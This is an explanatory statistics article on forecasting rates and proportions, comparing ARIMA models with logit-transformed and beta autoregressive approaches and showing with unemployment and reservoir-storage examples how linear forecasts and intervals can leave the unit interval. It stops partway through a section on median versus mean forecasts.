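# Forecasting rates and proportions with beta autoregressive models, and why ARIMA forecasts can leave the unit interval

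## Time series of rates and proportions, and the ARIMA model

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals. In a time series of rates or proportions, each measurement is a fraction of a whole, so it lies between 0 and 1. One example is the unemployment rate, the share of the labor force without a job. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the US rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point in November 2026 to 4.0%, or 0.040 as a proportion. Forecasters often use ARIMA models for such series. These linear models do not include the bounds, so their forecasts can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Statisticians have developed beta autoregressive models as an alternative whose forecasts always stay between 0 and 1.

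The energy stored in reservoirs is another standard example. Grillenzoni (2025), in *Comparison of Linear and Beta Autoregressive Models*, studied the energy that the water stored in South Brazil could generate, as a proportion of total capacity, over 214 months from July 2000 to April 2018. This series is near the top of the range much of the time, while US unemployment stays near the bottom. *Quantile autoregressive moving average models for ratio-based bounded time series* (2026) describes how forecasts of stored energy help in planning for water scarcity in Southeast Brazil, a region central to the country's power system. Bayer, Pumi and colleagues (2023), in *Inflated beta autoregressive moving average models*, give relative humidity and the proportion of votes in an election as further examples. Epidemiologists also track the infected share of a population.

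### Which data count as continuous proportions

The unit interval, written (0,1), contains the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. Humidity records from the Amazon often contain many values of exactly 1, as Bayer and colleagues point out, and reservoir records often contain many zeros. Such series need a model that assigns positive probability to values of exactly 0 or 1. Kieschnick and McCullough (2003), in *Regression analysis of variates observed on (0,1)*, sorted proportions into four distributional categories and focused on the first, which covers the open interval.

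A quantity y that always lies between other known limits a and b can be rescaled to (y − a)/(b − a), which lies between 0 and 1. A forecast f on the new scale converts back to a + (b − a)f. Hyndman (2014), in *Forecasting within limits*, imagined egg prices confined between 50 and 400 cents a dozen. A price of 120 cents then becomes 70/350, or 0.2. Converting a percentage to a proportion is the same operation with a = 0 and b = 100. Not all percentages have these bounds, though. Singapore's exports, for example, exceed 100% of its GDP.

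Some proportions come from counts. If 3 of the 20 patients on a ward test positive, the share is 0.15, and with 20 patients it can take only 21 different values. The share alone doesn't show how many patients were tested, which affects the precision of the estimate. The proportion is the same for 300 out of 2,000 patients, but the larger sample gives an estimate of the underlying probability with a tenth of the standard error. Binomial models use the total as well as the share, because they treat the count as a number of successes in a known number of trials. In *Analysing continuous proportions in ecology and evolution*, Douma and Weedon (2019) make the first split in their decision tree for choosing a method between proportions from counts and those from continuous measurements. They recommend binomial or logistic regression for two-category proportions from counts, and beta regression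 for those from continuous measurements such as area, time or mass.

Stored energy is continuous because it is not a count of successes in a number of trials. The unemployment rate is less clearly continuous because it is a ratio of two counts of people, but the counts are so large that its possible values lie very close together. Cribari-Neto and Zeileis (2010), in *Beta Regression in R*, accept a continuous model for a proportion of successes when the number of trials is large enough. They see an advantage in it when the trials are not independent, where the standard binomial model can be too strict.

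A whole may also have more than two parts, as soil does with sand, silt and clay, whose shares sum to one. A single number y describes a whole with two parts, because the other share is 1 − y. When there are more parts, separate forecasts of each share need not sum to one, so a model has to treat the shares jointly. For data without a time dimension, Douma and Weedon recommend Dirichlet regression, which extends beta regression to several shares. *Bayesian Model Selection for Beta Autoregressive Processes* (2010) traces work on time series of several shares back to a model from 1993. The beta autoregressive models concern one continuous proportion at a time.

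### The parts of an ARIMA model

ARIMA stands for autoregressive integrated moving average. Write y_t for the value of the series at time t. An autoregressive term makes the present value depend on earlier ones, and with a single lag the model is

y_t = α + φ_1 y_{t−1} + ε_t

Here α is the intercept, φ_1 is the autoregressive coefficient and ε_t is the error, the part of y_t that past values do not predict. This model is called AR(1), and an AR(p) model has p lags. If φ_1 is 0.5 and a shock raises the series by 0.02, the rise halves each period, to 0.01 after one period and 0.005 after two.

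A moving average term uses past errors in place of past values:

y_t = α + ε_t + θ_1 ε_{t−1}

With θ_1 = 0.5, the same shock of 0.02 adds 0.01 to the next value and nothing to any later one. Nobody observes the errors directly. Software reconstructs them as residuals, the gaps between the observed values and the model's one-step predictions. (The moving averages that people use to smooth a jagged chart are a different thing.)

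Both formulas suit a stationary series, which the OTexts textbook chapter *ARIMA models* defines as one whose statistical properties do not depend on when it is observed. Its mean and variance stay constant, and the correlation between two values depends only on the time between them. A trend or a seasonal pattern makes a series non-stationary. A series in the unit interval can also be non-stationary, even though it cannot grow without limit. Grillenzoni found that the level and covariance of US unemployment changed over time.

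An AR(1) model is stationary when φ_1 lies between −1 and 1. At φ_1 = 1, the effects of shocks never fade, and if α is also zero, the series is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus an error. The standard way to handle this is differencing, or modelling the changes y′_t = y_t − y_{t−1} instead of the levels. For US unemployment in November 2026, the change was −0.001. The "integrated" in ARIMA refers to adding the changes back up to recover the levels. For monthly data with a yearly cycle, such as the Brazilian reservoir series, a forecaster can instead subtract the value from twelve months earlier.

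Together these parts give the full equation:

y′_t = α + φ_1 y′_{t−1} + … + φ_p y′_{t−p} + θ_1 ε_{t−1} + … + θ_q ε_{t−q} + ε_t

This is an ARIMA(p,d,q) model, where d is the number of rounds of differencing. With d = 0 the equation applies to the series itself, and the name shortens to ARMA(p,q). OTexts gives the example of Egypt's annual exports as a percentage of GDP from 1960 to 2017, for which automatic selection produced an ARIMA(2,0,1) model. This model has two autoregressive terms, one moving average term and no differencing. The estimates were φ_1 = 1.68, φ_2 = −0.80 and θ_1 = −0.69, with an intercept of 2.56 and an error standard deviation of 2.84 percentage points.

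Forecasters usually assume that the errors are independent and Gaussian (normal), with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ at every date. A Gaussian error can take any real value, and the model simply adds it to the other terms, so y_t can fall outside the unit interval.

### A forecast two steps ahead

The origin of a forecast is the last observation it uses. The horizon, h, is the number of steps from the origin to the date being forecast. A point forecast is a single number for that date, usually the expected value of the series given everything known at the origin. For one step ahead, this is the conditional mean, μ_t, the expected value of y_t given everything observed before t. In the AR(1) model, the error has mean zero whatever came before it, so μ_t = α + φ_1 y_{t−1}.

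Grillenzoni fitted an autoregressive model with twelve lags to monthly US unemployment from January 1948 to April 2025, dropped the lags that were not statistically significant, and arrived at an AR(1):

y_t = 0.0017 + 0.970 y_{t−1} + ε_t, with σ = 0.0041

Take November 2026 as the origin, with y = 0.0400. The forecast for December, at h = 1, is

0.0017 + 0.970 × 0.0400 = 0.0405

For January 2027, at h = 2, the equation requires December's value, which is not yet known. A plug-in forecast puts December's forecast in its place, and zero in place of the unknown error:

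0.0017 + 0.970 × 0.0405 = 0.0410

In a linear model, this substitution gives the exact expected value two steps ahead. Repeating it moves the forecast towards the long-run mean, α/(1 − φ_1), which here is 0.0017/0.030, or about 0.057. The forecast closes 3% of the remaining gap each month, so half the initial gap is left after almost two years. Forecasts from a pure moving average model with q terms are constant beyond q steps, which is one reason Grillenzoni kept to autoregressive models for forecasts up to a year ahead. A random walk forecast equals the last observation at every horizon.

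A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, and its coverage is the share of cases in which it does. Hitchcock, in *STAT 520*, a set of lecture slides, separates it from a confidence interval on the ground that its target, the future observation, is itself random. With Gaussian errors, the 95% interval one step ahead is the point forecast plus or minus 1.96σ. For December that gives 0.0405 ± 0.0080. The January value contains its own error and also 0.970 times December's, so the variance of the forecast error grows to σ²(1 + 0.970²) and its standard deviation to 0.0057. Continuing in the same way:

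| Horizon | Point forecast | Standard deviation of forecast error | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0405 | 0.0041 | 0.0325 to 0.0485 |
| 2 months | 0.0410 | 0.0057 | 0.0298 to 0.0522 |
| 12 months | 0.0451 | 0.0121 | 0.0213 to 0.0689 |
| Long run | 0.0567 | 0.0169 | 0.0236 to 0.0897 |

Forecast intervals from a stationary ARIMA model widen with the horizon and then level off, but if the model includes differencing, they keep widening without limit.

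These widths may be inaccurate. The point forecasts need only errors with mean zero, but the factor 1.96 assumes Gaussian errors, and Grillenzoni rejected normality for the residuals of the twelve-lag model. The sample also includes the jump in unemployment in April 2020, at the start of the pandemic, which inflates σ. For 1949 to 2019 alone, a model with lags of one and six months had an error standard deviation of 0.0018, which would make the one-step interval less than half as wide. However, ARIMA intervals tend to be too narrow, according to OTexts, because the calculation treats the estimated coefficients and the choice of p, d and q as certain.

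### The logit

The ARIMA equation can produce any real number, while a proportion has to stay in (0,1). The function that statisticians most often use to pass between the two scales is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(y) = log(y/(1 − y))

Its inverse takes any real number x back to a proportion:

y = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

| Proportion y | Odds y/(1 − y) | logit(y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | −2.94 |
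| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 4.60 |

The logit stretches the scale near the ends. It rises by 2.20 between 0.5 and 0.9 and by 2.40 between 0.9 and 0.99, although the second interval is less than a quarter as long. This is because the remainder shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 over the second interval, and the odds increase elevenfold. The function is symmetric about one half, so the logit of 0.01 is −4.60. The inverse logit stays below 1 even when x is large; at x = 10 it is 0.99995. The logit is undefined at the end points, since the formula involves the logarithm of zero at 0 and division by zero at 1.

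*Bayesian Model Selection for Beta Autoregressive Processes* describes two ways of modelling bounded data. The older one maps the data onto the real line and then uses standard time series models, while the other uses a distribution defined on the interval itself. The older approach applies the logit to each observation y_t, whereas a beta autoregressive model applies it to the conditional mean μ_t.

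## How an ARIMA forecast leaves the unit interval

Depending on its coefficients, an ARIMA equation can give point forecasts below 0 or above 1, which are impossible values for a proportion. Palm (2017), in *Bootstrap-based inferential improvements in beta autoregressive moving average model*, mentions relative humidity above 100% and mortality rates below 0% as examples. A prediction interval crosses a bound sooner than its point forecast does, because it extends to both sides of the forecast.

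### The condition for point forecasts

Take an AR(1) model with φ_1 between 0 and 1 and long-run mean m = α/(1 − φ_1). From the last observation y_n, the forecast h steps ahead is

(1 − φ_1^h) m + φ_1^h y_n

This is a weighted average of m and y_n. If both lie in the unit interval, the forecast does too at every horizon. The AR(1) model for US unemployment, with φ_1 = 0.970 and a long-run mean of 0.057, therefore never gives a point forecast outside the interval.

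With a negative coefficient, however, the forecast can leave the unit interval. If φ_1 = −0.5 and the mean is 0.8, the intercept is 1.2, and the forecast after a value of 0.3 is 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.05. Because the last value was 0.5 below the mean, the forecast is 0.25 above it, but the mean is only 0.2 below 1.

With p lags, the one-step forecast is

μ_t = α + φ_1 y_{t−1} + … + φ_p y_{t−p}

Suppose the past values can be any numbers in the unit interval. The forecast is lowest when the values with positive coefficients are close to 0 and those with negative coefficients are close to 1. It then comes close to α plus the sum of the negative coefficients. The opposite arrangement brings it close to α plus the sum of the positive ones. If at least one coefficient is not zero, the forecast stays inside for every possible past exactly when

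α + (sum of the negative φ_i) ≥ 0 and α + (sum of the positive φ_i) ≤ 1

The condition can hold with equality because the past values never reach 0 or 1. It also keeps forecasts at longer horizons inside the interval, since each one uses only past values and earlier forecasts that are already inside it.

Together, the two inequalities require the absolute values of the coefficients to sum to at most 1. This condition is stricter than stationarity, so a stationary model can fail it. *Bayesian Model Selection for Beta Autoregressive Processes* uses a special case for a beta model with a linear mean, where the intercept and all coefficients are positive and sum to less than 1. This keeps the conditional mean between the intercept and that sum. Grande, Pumi and Cybis (2023), in *Bayesian Analysis of Beta Autoregressive Moving Average Models*, call that framework quite restrictive because of its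 conditions on the coefficients.

Moving average terms usually make the condition harder to meet. Each past error is a past value minus its forecast, so a model with these terms is normally equivalent to an autoregression with infinitely many lags. For an ARMA(1,1) model with φ_1 = 0.5 and θ_1 = 0.5, the coefficients of that autoregression are 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. Their absolute values sum to 2, so whatever the intercept, some sequence of past values inside the unit interval gives a forecast outside it.

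### The stored-energy series of South Brazil

A model fitted to the proportion of hydroelectric energy stored in South Brazil fails the test. *Essays on Double Bounded Time Series Analysis* (Scher, 2022) describes the same 214 monthly averages that Grillenzoni used. They range from 0.298 to 0.986, with a mean of 0.702, a median of 0.727 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and many are close to 1. Scher found no evidence of a yearly cycle in this series, so models of it need no seasonal differencing. In a longer version that runs to May 2021, the minimum is 0.150 and the mean is 0.661.

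Grillenzoni fitted a linear AR(3) model to the first 150 months:

y_t = 0.156 + 1.146 y_{t−1} − 0.439 y_{t−2} + 0.068 y_{t−3} + ε_t, with σ = 0.104

The model is stationary, and its long-run mean is 0.156/0.225 = 0.69, close to the average of the series. It fails both parts of the condition, as does the unemployment model with lags of one and six months that Grillenzoni fitted to the years 1949 to 2019:

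| Linear model | α plus negative coefficients | α plus positive coefficients | Can a point forecast leave (0,1)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US unemployment, AR(1) | 0.002 | 0.972 | No |
| US unemployment, lags 1 and 6 | −0.123 | 1.110 | Yes |
| Stored energy, AR(3) | −0.283 | 1.370 | Yes |

Suppose the stored-energy proportion has been 0.50, 0.70 and 0.98 in three successive months. The forecast for the next month is

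0.156 + 1.146 × 0.98 − 0.439 × 0.70 + 0.068 × 0.50 = 1.006

Rearranging the equation shows where the excess comes from:

μ_t = 0.156 + 0.775 y_{t−1} + 0.371 (y_{t−1} − y_{t−2}) − 0.068 (y_{t−2} − y_{t−3})

The first two terms depend only on the latest level and can never exceed 0.931. At 0.98 they give 0.916, which would have been the whole forecast if the level had been steady. The third term carries part of the latest change forward, and here it adds 0.371 × 0.28, or 0.104. The last term subtracts 0.014. A forecast above 1 therefore requires a nearly full reservoir and a recent rise of about a fifth of capacity or more in one month. The plug-in forecast for the following month is back below 1, at 0.926.

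When past values stay within the range of the series, 0.298 to 0.986, the model's forecasts can go as high as 1.22 but no lower than 0.08, so they cannot fall below 0.

The predictor of a stationary AR(1) model with a positive coefficient lies in the unit interval. Grillenzoni remarks that this is naturally true of stationary autoregressive models in general, but the AR(3) model in the same article is a counterexample. A model that fails the condition may still produce forecasts inside the interval in practice. For the unemployment model with two lags to give a negative forecast, the rate would have to fall by almost nine tenths in five months, for instance from 4.3% to 0.4%. Grillenzoni found no unemployment forecasts outside the interval.

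### Drift and widening intervals

Differencing can also lead to forecasts outside the interval. If the model for the changes has a nonzero intercept, the forecasts of the level follow a sloped straight line in the long run and eventually leave the interval. The simplest case is a random walk with an intercept, or drift. With a drift of 0.02 per step, forecasts starting from 0.90 reach 1.00 at the fifth step and 1.02 at the sixth.

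The usual estimate of the drift is the average change over the sample, (y_n − y_1)/(n − 1). For a proportion observed over 214 months, the drift is less than 1/213, or about 0.005 a month, in either direction. A short sample can give a much larger drift. If the reservoir level rises from 0.40 to 0.90 over 24 monthly observations, the drift is 0.022 a month, and the forecasts pass 1 at the fifth step.

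Without drift, the point forecast of a random walk stays inside, but its interval eventually crosses a bound, because the standard deviation of the forecast error after h steps is σ√h. From 0.05 with σ = 0.01, the lower end of the 95% interval is

0.05 − 1.96 × 0.01 × √h

This equals 0.002 at step six and −0.002 at step seven. At longer horizons a growing part of the interval covers negative values.

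A stationary model's forecast interval may also level off outside 0 and 1. In the long run, the forecast distribution has roughly the mean and standard deviation of the series itself. For stored energy, a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.70 and standard deviation 0.20 gives a 95% interval from 0.31 to 1.10 and puts about 7% of the probability above 1.

Near a bound, even a single step is enough. If the point forecast is f and the errors are Gaussian, the probability above 1 is 1 − Φ((1 − f)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With the AR(3) model's σ of 0.104:

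| Point forecast | Upper end of the 95% interval | Probability above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.904 | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.004 | 2.7% |
| 0.90 | 1.104 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 1.154 | 32% |
| 0.98 | 1.184 | 42% |

All five point forecasts are possible values, and the last is within the observed range of the series. But when the point forecast is 0.95, the model assigns a probability of almost one third to the reservoir being more than full.

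Palm, Bayer and Cintra (2022), in *Prediction Intervals in the Beta Autoregressive Moving Average Model*, found the same problem at the lower bound. They studied the water level of the Cantareira system, the reservoirs of metropolitan São Paulo, from January 2003 to July 2015. The level fell from 0.997 in April 2010 to a minimum of 0.061 by January 2015. They set aside the last ten months, which include that minimum, and computed 90% prediction intervals for them. The intervals from a standard ARMA model had lower limits below zero, implying a negative amount of water.

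### How often point forecasts exceed 1

For every subsample of the South Brazil series with at least 24 observations, Scher computed forecasts one to six months ahead with two methods. The first was a Gaussian ARMA model, with the number of lags chosen by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. The second was Holt's exponential smoothing, which estimates the current level and trend and extends the trend in a straight line. Scher found 12 subsamples in which at least one forecast exceeded 1, which is impossible for this series.

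Scher did not give the total number of subsamples. If they all begin in July 2000 and end at successive months from the 24th to the 208th (the last month before the six that Scher kept for evaluation), there are 185 subsamples, and the 12 cases are about 6.5% of them. This is an upper limit for ARMA, because some of the 12 cases may come from Holt's method alone. The share of individual forecasts above 1 may be lower still, because each subsample yields twelve forecasts and counts as a case if even one of them exceeds 1.

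Grillenzoni also found that some forecasts from the linear AR(3) model passed 1 and had to be censored, or replaced with 1. Grillenzoni describes these cases as sporadic and gives no count. The AR(2) model that Grillenzoni preferred had lower forecast errors, and the AR(3) model's third coefficient was not statistically significant.

Impossible point forecasts are thus uncommon even in a series that spends much of its time near the upper bound, and they cannot have much effect on average forecast errors. But the bounds matter even when a forecaster sees no impossible forecasts, because they also shape the errors of forecasts that stay inside the interval.

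### Faults that remain when forecasts stay inside

The variance of a proportion has to shrink as its mean approaches a bound. For any y between 0 and 1, y² is less than y, so the mean of y² is less than μ. The variance is the mean of y² minus μ², which gives

variance < μ(1 − μ)

This limit on the standard deviation is 0.5 at μ = 0.5 but only 0.0995 at μ = 0.99. The AR(3) model's constant σ of 0.104 is therefore impossible at a forecast of 0.99, whatever the shape of the distribution. For realistic distributions, it is already too large at forecasts well below 0.99.

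A constant σ is an average over months with different amounts of uncertainty. Suppose the true standard deviation is 0.12 when the reservoirs are half full and 0.05 when they are almost full, and a forecaster uses 0.104 for both. With roughly Gaussian errors, the nominal 95% interval covers about 91% of outcomes when the reservoirs are half full and practically all outcomes when they are almost full. Average coverage over the whole sample could still be close to 95%, so checking only the average would not reveal the problem.

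The evidence on changing variance in the stored-energy series is mixed. Grillenzoni applied Engle's test to the residuals of the linear AR(3) model and did not reject constant variance (p = 0.51). However, that test is designed to detect large errors that follow other large errors, not a variance that depends on the level of the series. Scher compared beta models and rejected the version in which the variance is strictly proportional to μ(1 − μ). The estimates suggest that the variance falls even faster than this as the reservoirs fill.

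The distribution of the errors also becomes skewed near a bound. When the forecast is 0.95, the outcome can be at most 0.05 higher, but it can be far lower. If the forecast is right on average, small positive errors have to be more common than negative ones to balance a few large falls. A symmetric interval from 0.746 to 1.154 therefore extends too far upwards and may not extend far enough downwards. The skew also makes the mean differ from the median, and *Quantile autoregressive moving average models for ratio-based bounded time series* criticises models of the conditional mean for this reason.

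Changing variance also affects estimation. Least squares can still estimate the coefficients consistently, but it weights every month equally, even though months with less noise carry more information. The usual formula for the standard errors assumes constant variance, so the standard errors can be too large or too small, and significance tests based on them can keep a useless lag or drop a useful one. Grillenzoni describes a common remedy, the sandwich estimator, which replaces the single error variance in the formula with each month's squared residual. This corrects the standard errors in large samples but not the prediction intervals, which still use one σ and are symmetric.

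### Clipping the forecasts

A forecaster could replace every forecast above 1 with 1 and every forecast below 0 with 0. This always reduces the error of a point forecast outside the interval, because the outcome lies inside it and the nearest bound is therefore closer to the outcome. If the outcome is 0.95, clipping 1.006 to 1 reduces the error from 0.056 to 0.050. Grillenzoni similarly argues in favour of linear models that forecasts outside the range are easy to detect and correct.

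Clipping the forecast to 1 reduces its error by at most the excess over the bound, here 0.006. A forecast of 0.99 from the same equation may be just as much too high, but clipping does not change it. A proportion can have an expected value of exactly 1 only if it is certain to equal 1, and a month of heavy rain does not make that certain. The result is worse with an upward drift, because the clipped forecasts stay at 1 for all later horizons, implying that the reservoirs remain full forever. Clipping also leaves the source of the problem, the straight-line trend, in the model.

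When forecasting several steps ahead, the forecaster also has to decide whether to clip each forecast before using it to compute the next, or to clip only after computing them all. In the stored-energy example, the second month's forecast is 0.926 if the equation uses 1.006 for the first month, and 0.919 if it uses the clipped value. These are different forecasting methods, although their results differ little here.

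Clipping the interval [0.746, 1.154] at 1 doesn't change its coverage, because no outcome can be above 1. But clipping doesn't correct coverage that was already wrong, and it leaves the lower end where the symmetric formula put it.

The difficulty is greater for a full probability distribution. When the point forecast is 0.95, 32% of the probability lies above 1, and the forecaster has to reassign it. Moving it all to exactly 1 implies a 32% chance that the reservoirs are exactly full, although the highest monthly value in the series is 0.986. It also lowers the mean of the distribution to 0.93, so the mean no longer matches the point forecast. Discarding the 32% and rescaling the rest lowers the mean further, to 0.90.

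Clipping is therefore reasonable for an occasional point forecast that slightly exceeds the bound. It works poorly for estimating risks, such as the probability that the reservoirs will exceed 98% of capacity. A transformation such as the logit makes clipping unnecessary because the model is then fitted on a scale without bounds.

### Unit roots in a bounded series

A series has a unit root when, like a random walk, it needs differencing to become stationary. The variance of a random walk h steps after a known starting point is hσ². This growth cannot continue in the unit interval, where a variable with mean μ has a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), which is never more than 1/4. With σ = 0.104, a random walk's variance would pass 1/4 at step 24, after two years of monthly data. With σ = 0.01, it would take 2,500 steps to reach 1/4, although the bounds would affect the series long before then.

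Strictly speaking, then, no proportion follows a random walk. Yet many proportions behave like one for long periods, and economists have often modelled unemployment rates that way. Cavaliere (2003), in *Limited time series with a unit root*, gave this behaviour a precise definition. A bounded unit root process moves like an ordinary one as long as its next step stays within the limits. When a step would cross a limit, an additional term pushes the process back just enough to keep it inside:

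y_t = y_{t−1} + ε_t + (push up at the lower bound) − (push down at the upper bound)

Both pushes are zero at all other times. In the middle of the range, the process has no tendency to return to a mean.

This creates a problem for standard unit root tests, which reject the null hypothesis of a unit root when the series tends to return towards a mean. A bounded random walk turns back only at its limits, but this can lead a test to reject the unit root as if the series were ordinarily mean-reverting. Cavaliere and Xu (2014), in *Testing for unit roots in bounded time series*, note that conventional tests reject a true unit root too often when a series is bounded, however long it is. They propose tests that remain valid for bounded series.

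How much a bound matters depends on its distance from the starting value, relative to the distance the series typically covers over the sample. Cavaliere measures this by

c = (distance to the bound)/(λ√T)

where T is the number of observations and λ is the long-run standard deviation of the changes, which equals σ if the changes are uncorrelated. Take 200 months, a starting value of 0.05 and λ = 0.01, so that λ√T is 0.141. The lower bound is then at 0.35 on this scale and the upper bound at 6.7. The first is close enough to distort the test, while the second is practically irrelevant.

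Cavaliere found a similar imbalance in the unemployment rate of adult men in the United States from January 1948 to August 1999. On this scale, the upper bound was more than 10 units away and the lower bound about 0.325 units away. With a lower bound that close, a test designed to reject a true unit root 5% of the time rejects it about 28% of the time. The test statistic was −2.02, beyond the standard critical value of −1.95, so the usual procedure rejected the unit root. Correcting for the bounds changed the critical value to −2.80, and the test no longer rejected the unit root. A second version of the test, which subtracts the sample mean first, also rejected the unit root before the correction but not after it.

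The practical bounds on a rate may also be narrower than its logical bounds. Unemployment never falls to zero in practice, and Cavaliere repeated the calculation with a floor of 1.9%. The corrected critical value fell further, to −2.99, and the test again did not reject the unit root.

An error in either direction makes forecasts worse. If the test wrongly rejects a unit root, the forecaster fits a stationary model, and its forecasts return to a mean even though the series does not revert to it in the middle of its range. If the bounds are far away, the test behaves as usual and may lead the forecaster to difference the series. Differencing can work well for a few steps, but at long horizons the forecast intervals will widen past the bounds.

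Grande and colleagues argue that testing a series with two bounds for a unit root is not even a well-posed problem, because a random walk in a bounded range is not well defined. Cavaliere's definition partly resolves this objection, and they cite the later published work on that definition. They instead look for unit roots on the scale of the link function, where there are no bounds.

### When an ARIMA model is harmless

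As a first check, a forecaster can divide the distance between the point forecast and the nearer bound by the standard deviation of the forecast error at the longest horizon of interest. If the ratio is 3 or more, a Gaussian model puts at most about 0.13% of the probability beyond that bound. The twelve-month forecast of US unemployment is 0.0451 with a standard deviation of 0.0121, so the ratio is 3.7 and the probability of a negative rate is about 1 in 10,000. For stored energy one month ahead, the ratio is 2.9 at a forecast of 0.70 but only 0.5 at 0.95, so a model that is acceptable in a dry year can be misleading in a wet one.

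This check covers only impossible values, so a series can pass it and still have a variance that changes a lot with its level. If the variance is proportional to μ(1 − μ), the standard deviation at 0.3 or 0.7 is only 8% smaller than at 0.5, so a constant σ causes little error for a series that stays in that range. But as the level rises from 0.03 to 0.10, a range where unemployment rates often lie, the standard deviation grows by 76%. A linear model of unemployment may therefore never forecast a negative rate and yet give intervals that are too wide when unemployment is low and too narrow when it is high.

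A linear model can even be the correct model for a proportion if the errors are small enough. Grillenzoni simulated 500 series of 300 values each from

y_t = 0.25 + 0.5 y_{t−1} + ε_t

where the errors were skewed and had a standard deviation of about 0.06. One-step forecasts from this equation lie between 0.25 and 0.75, which leaves more than four standard deviations of room on either side. Least squares estimated φ_1 with a root mean squared error of 0.051, against 0.052 for a beta model. In a second simulation, the process was close to instability and the errors were small compared with its swings. There the linear estimates of φ_1 were worse, with an error of 0.067 against 0.049.

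## Transforming the series before fitting ARIMA

An early way to keep ARIMA forecasts inside the unit interval was to transform the data before fitting the model. Wallis (1987), in *Time Series Analysis of Bounded Economic Variables*, proposed taking the logit of each observation, modelling the logits with standard methods and transforming the forecasts back. A logit can take any real value, so Gaussian errors cannot push it out of range, and transforming it back always gives a value between 0 and 1. Wallis tried the method on two series of unemployment rates.

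### Forecasting on the logit scale

Write z_t for logit(y_t). A logit-ARIMA model is an ARIMA model for z_t, and Grillenzoni calls the autoregressive version the hybrid model because it lies between the linear and beta models. Take an invented example:

z_t = 0.4 + 0.8 z_{t−1} + ε_t, with σ = 0.6

If the last observed proportion is 0.98, its logit is 3.89. The forecasts of the next two logits are

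0.4 + 0.8 × 3.89 = 3.51

0.4 + 0.8 × 3.51 = 3.21

The model is linear in z_t, so the plug-in forecast is the exact expected value of the logit at every horizon. The forecaster applies the inverse logit only at the end, which gives 0.971 and 0.961, and transforms the ends of the prediction interval the same way. One step ahead, the 95% interval for the logit is 3.51 ± 1.96 × 0.6, or 2.34 to 4.69, which becomes 0.912 to 0.991 for the proportion.

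| Horizon | Mean of logit | Standard deviation of logit | Back-transformed forecast | 95% interval for the proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.51 | 0.60 | 0.971 | 0.912 to 0.991 |
| 2 | 3.21 | 0.77 | 0.961 | 0.846 to 0.991 |
| 12 | 2.13 | 1.00 | 0.894 | 0.544 to 0.983 |
| Long run | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.881 | 0.510 to 0.981 |

The intervals are asymmetric, as they should be near a bound. In the long run, the interval extends 0.37 below the forecast but only 0.10 above it. Hyndman explains that the transformation preserves the coverage because the inverse logit is increasing, so the proportion lies inside its interval exactly when the logit lies inside its own. But if the logits are not Gaussian, the coverage can be wrong on both scales.

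A forecaster can also simulate whole future paths by drawing random errors, running the equation forward and transforming every value back, which keeps each path inside (0,1). The forecaster can then estimate probabilities that separate intervals for each month don't give, such as the chance that a reservoir exceeds 95% of capacity at least once in the next six months.

The transformation also changes the shape of a trend. The forecast from a random walk with drift follows a straight line on the logit scale and an S-shaped curve on the original scale. Starting from 0.90 with a drift of 0.2 per step in the logit, the forecast is 0.968 after six steps and 0.998 after twenty. It never reaches 1, but a forecast that keeps approaching a full reservoir may still be poor.

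Uncertainty shrinks near the bounds as well. A small change δ in the logit changes the proportion by about y(1 − y)δ, so with σ = 0.2, the one-step standard deviation of the proportion is about 0.05 at y = 0.5 and 0.0095 at y = 0.95. The variance is roughly proportional to the square of y(1 − y), so it falls faster near the bounds than y(1 − y) does, in line with Scher's estimates for stored energy.

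Economists had often used the plain logarithm for unemployment rates. It keeps forecasts above 0 but not below 1, and it treats a rate and its complement differently. Wallis pointed out that a logit model gives equivalent results for the unemployment rate and the employment rate, because logit(1 − y) = −logit(y). A likelihood comparison of the two transformations favoured the logit only marginally, which is not surprising at low rates, where they almost coincide. For a rate of 4%, the logit is −3.18 and the logarithm is −3.22.

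Brunsdon and Smith (1998), in *The Time Series Analysis of Compositional Data*, extended the method to wholes with more than two parts. They split the Australian population into employed, unemployed and outside the labour force, and modelled the logarithms of the ratios of the first two shares to the third. The inverse transformation returns three positive shares that sum to one. They also proved that the choice of divisor does not affect the model of the shares.

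### Limits other than 0 and 1

For a quantity x between a and b, the scaled logit is

log((x − a)/(b − x))

and its inverse is a + (b − a)/(1 + exp(−z)). This combines the rescaling to the unit interval with the ordinary logit. The egg price of 120 cents, which rescaled to 0.2, becomes −1.39. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ARIMA_PLUS*, describe a forecasting system in Google's BigQuery data warehouse that uses this transformation when a user sets a lower and an upper limit.

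Thompson (1989), in *A transformation useful for bounding a forecast*, suggested a generalized logistic transformation for limits that the data could logically cross but that a statistician believes they are unlikely to. The 1.9% floor that Cavaliere tried for US unemployment is one such limit. A badly chosen limit can distort the forecasts. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook section *12.3 Ensuring forecasts stay within limits* applies the scaled logit to egg prices with an artificial floor of 50 cents, and the forecast distributions become extremely skewed. The scaled logit would also be undefined for any later observation below the floor.

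The true bounds of a series sometimes change over time. For example, *Adaptive Generalized Logit-Normal Distributions for Wind Power Short-Term Forecasting* (2020) notes that the upper bound on a wind farm's output is not always the farm's nominal capacity. *On tracking varying bounds when forecasting bounded time series* (2023) therefore estimates the upper bound as it changes and applies the method to ten-minute-ahead forecasts for Denmark's Anholt offshore wind farm. Estimating the bound is difficult because past observations may lie above its current estimate, where the model gives them zero probability.

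### The median instead of the mean

The main objection to logit-ARIMA is that back-transforming its point forecast does not generally give the mean of y, because the model describes the mean of the transformed variable. Palm and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer beta models.

An ARIMA model with Gaussian errors, fitted to the logits, forecasts their conditional mean, which is also their median because the Gaussian distribution is symmetric. The inverse logit preserves order, so applying it to this forecast gives the conditional median of y. Because the inverse logit is nonlinear, the result is generally not the conditional mean of y, which is the forecast that minimizes expected squared error.

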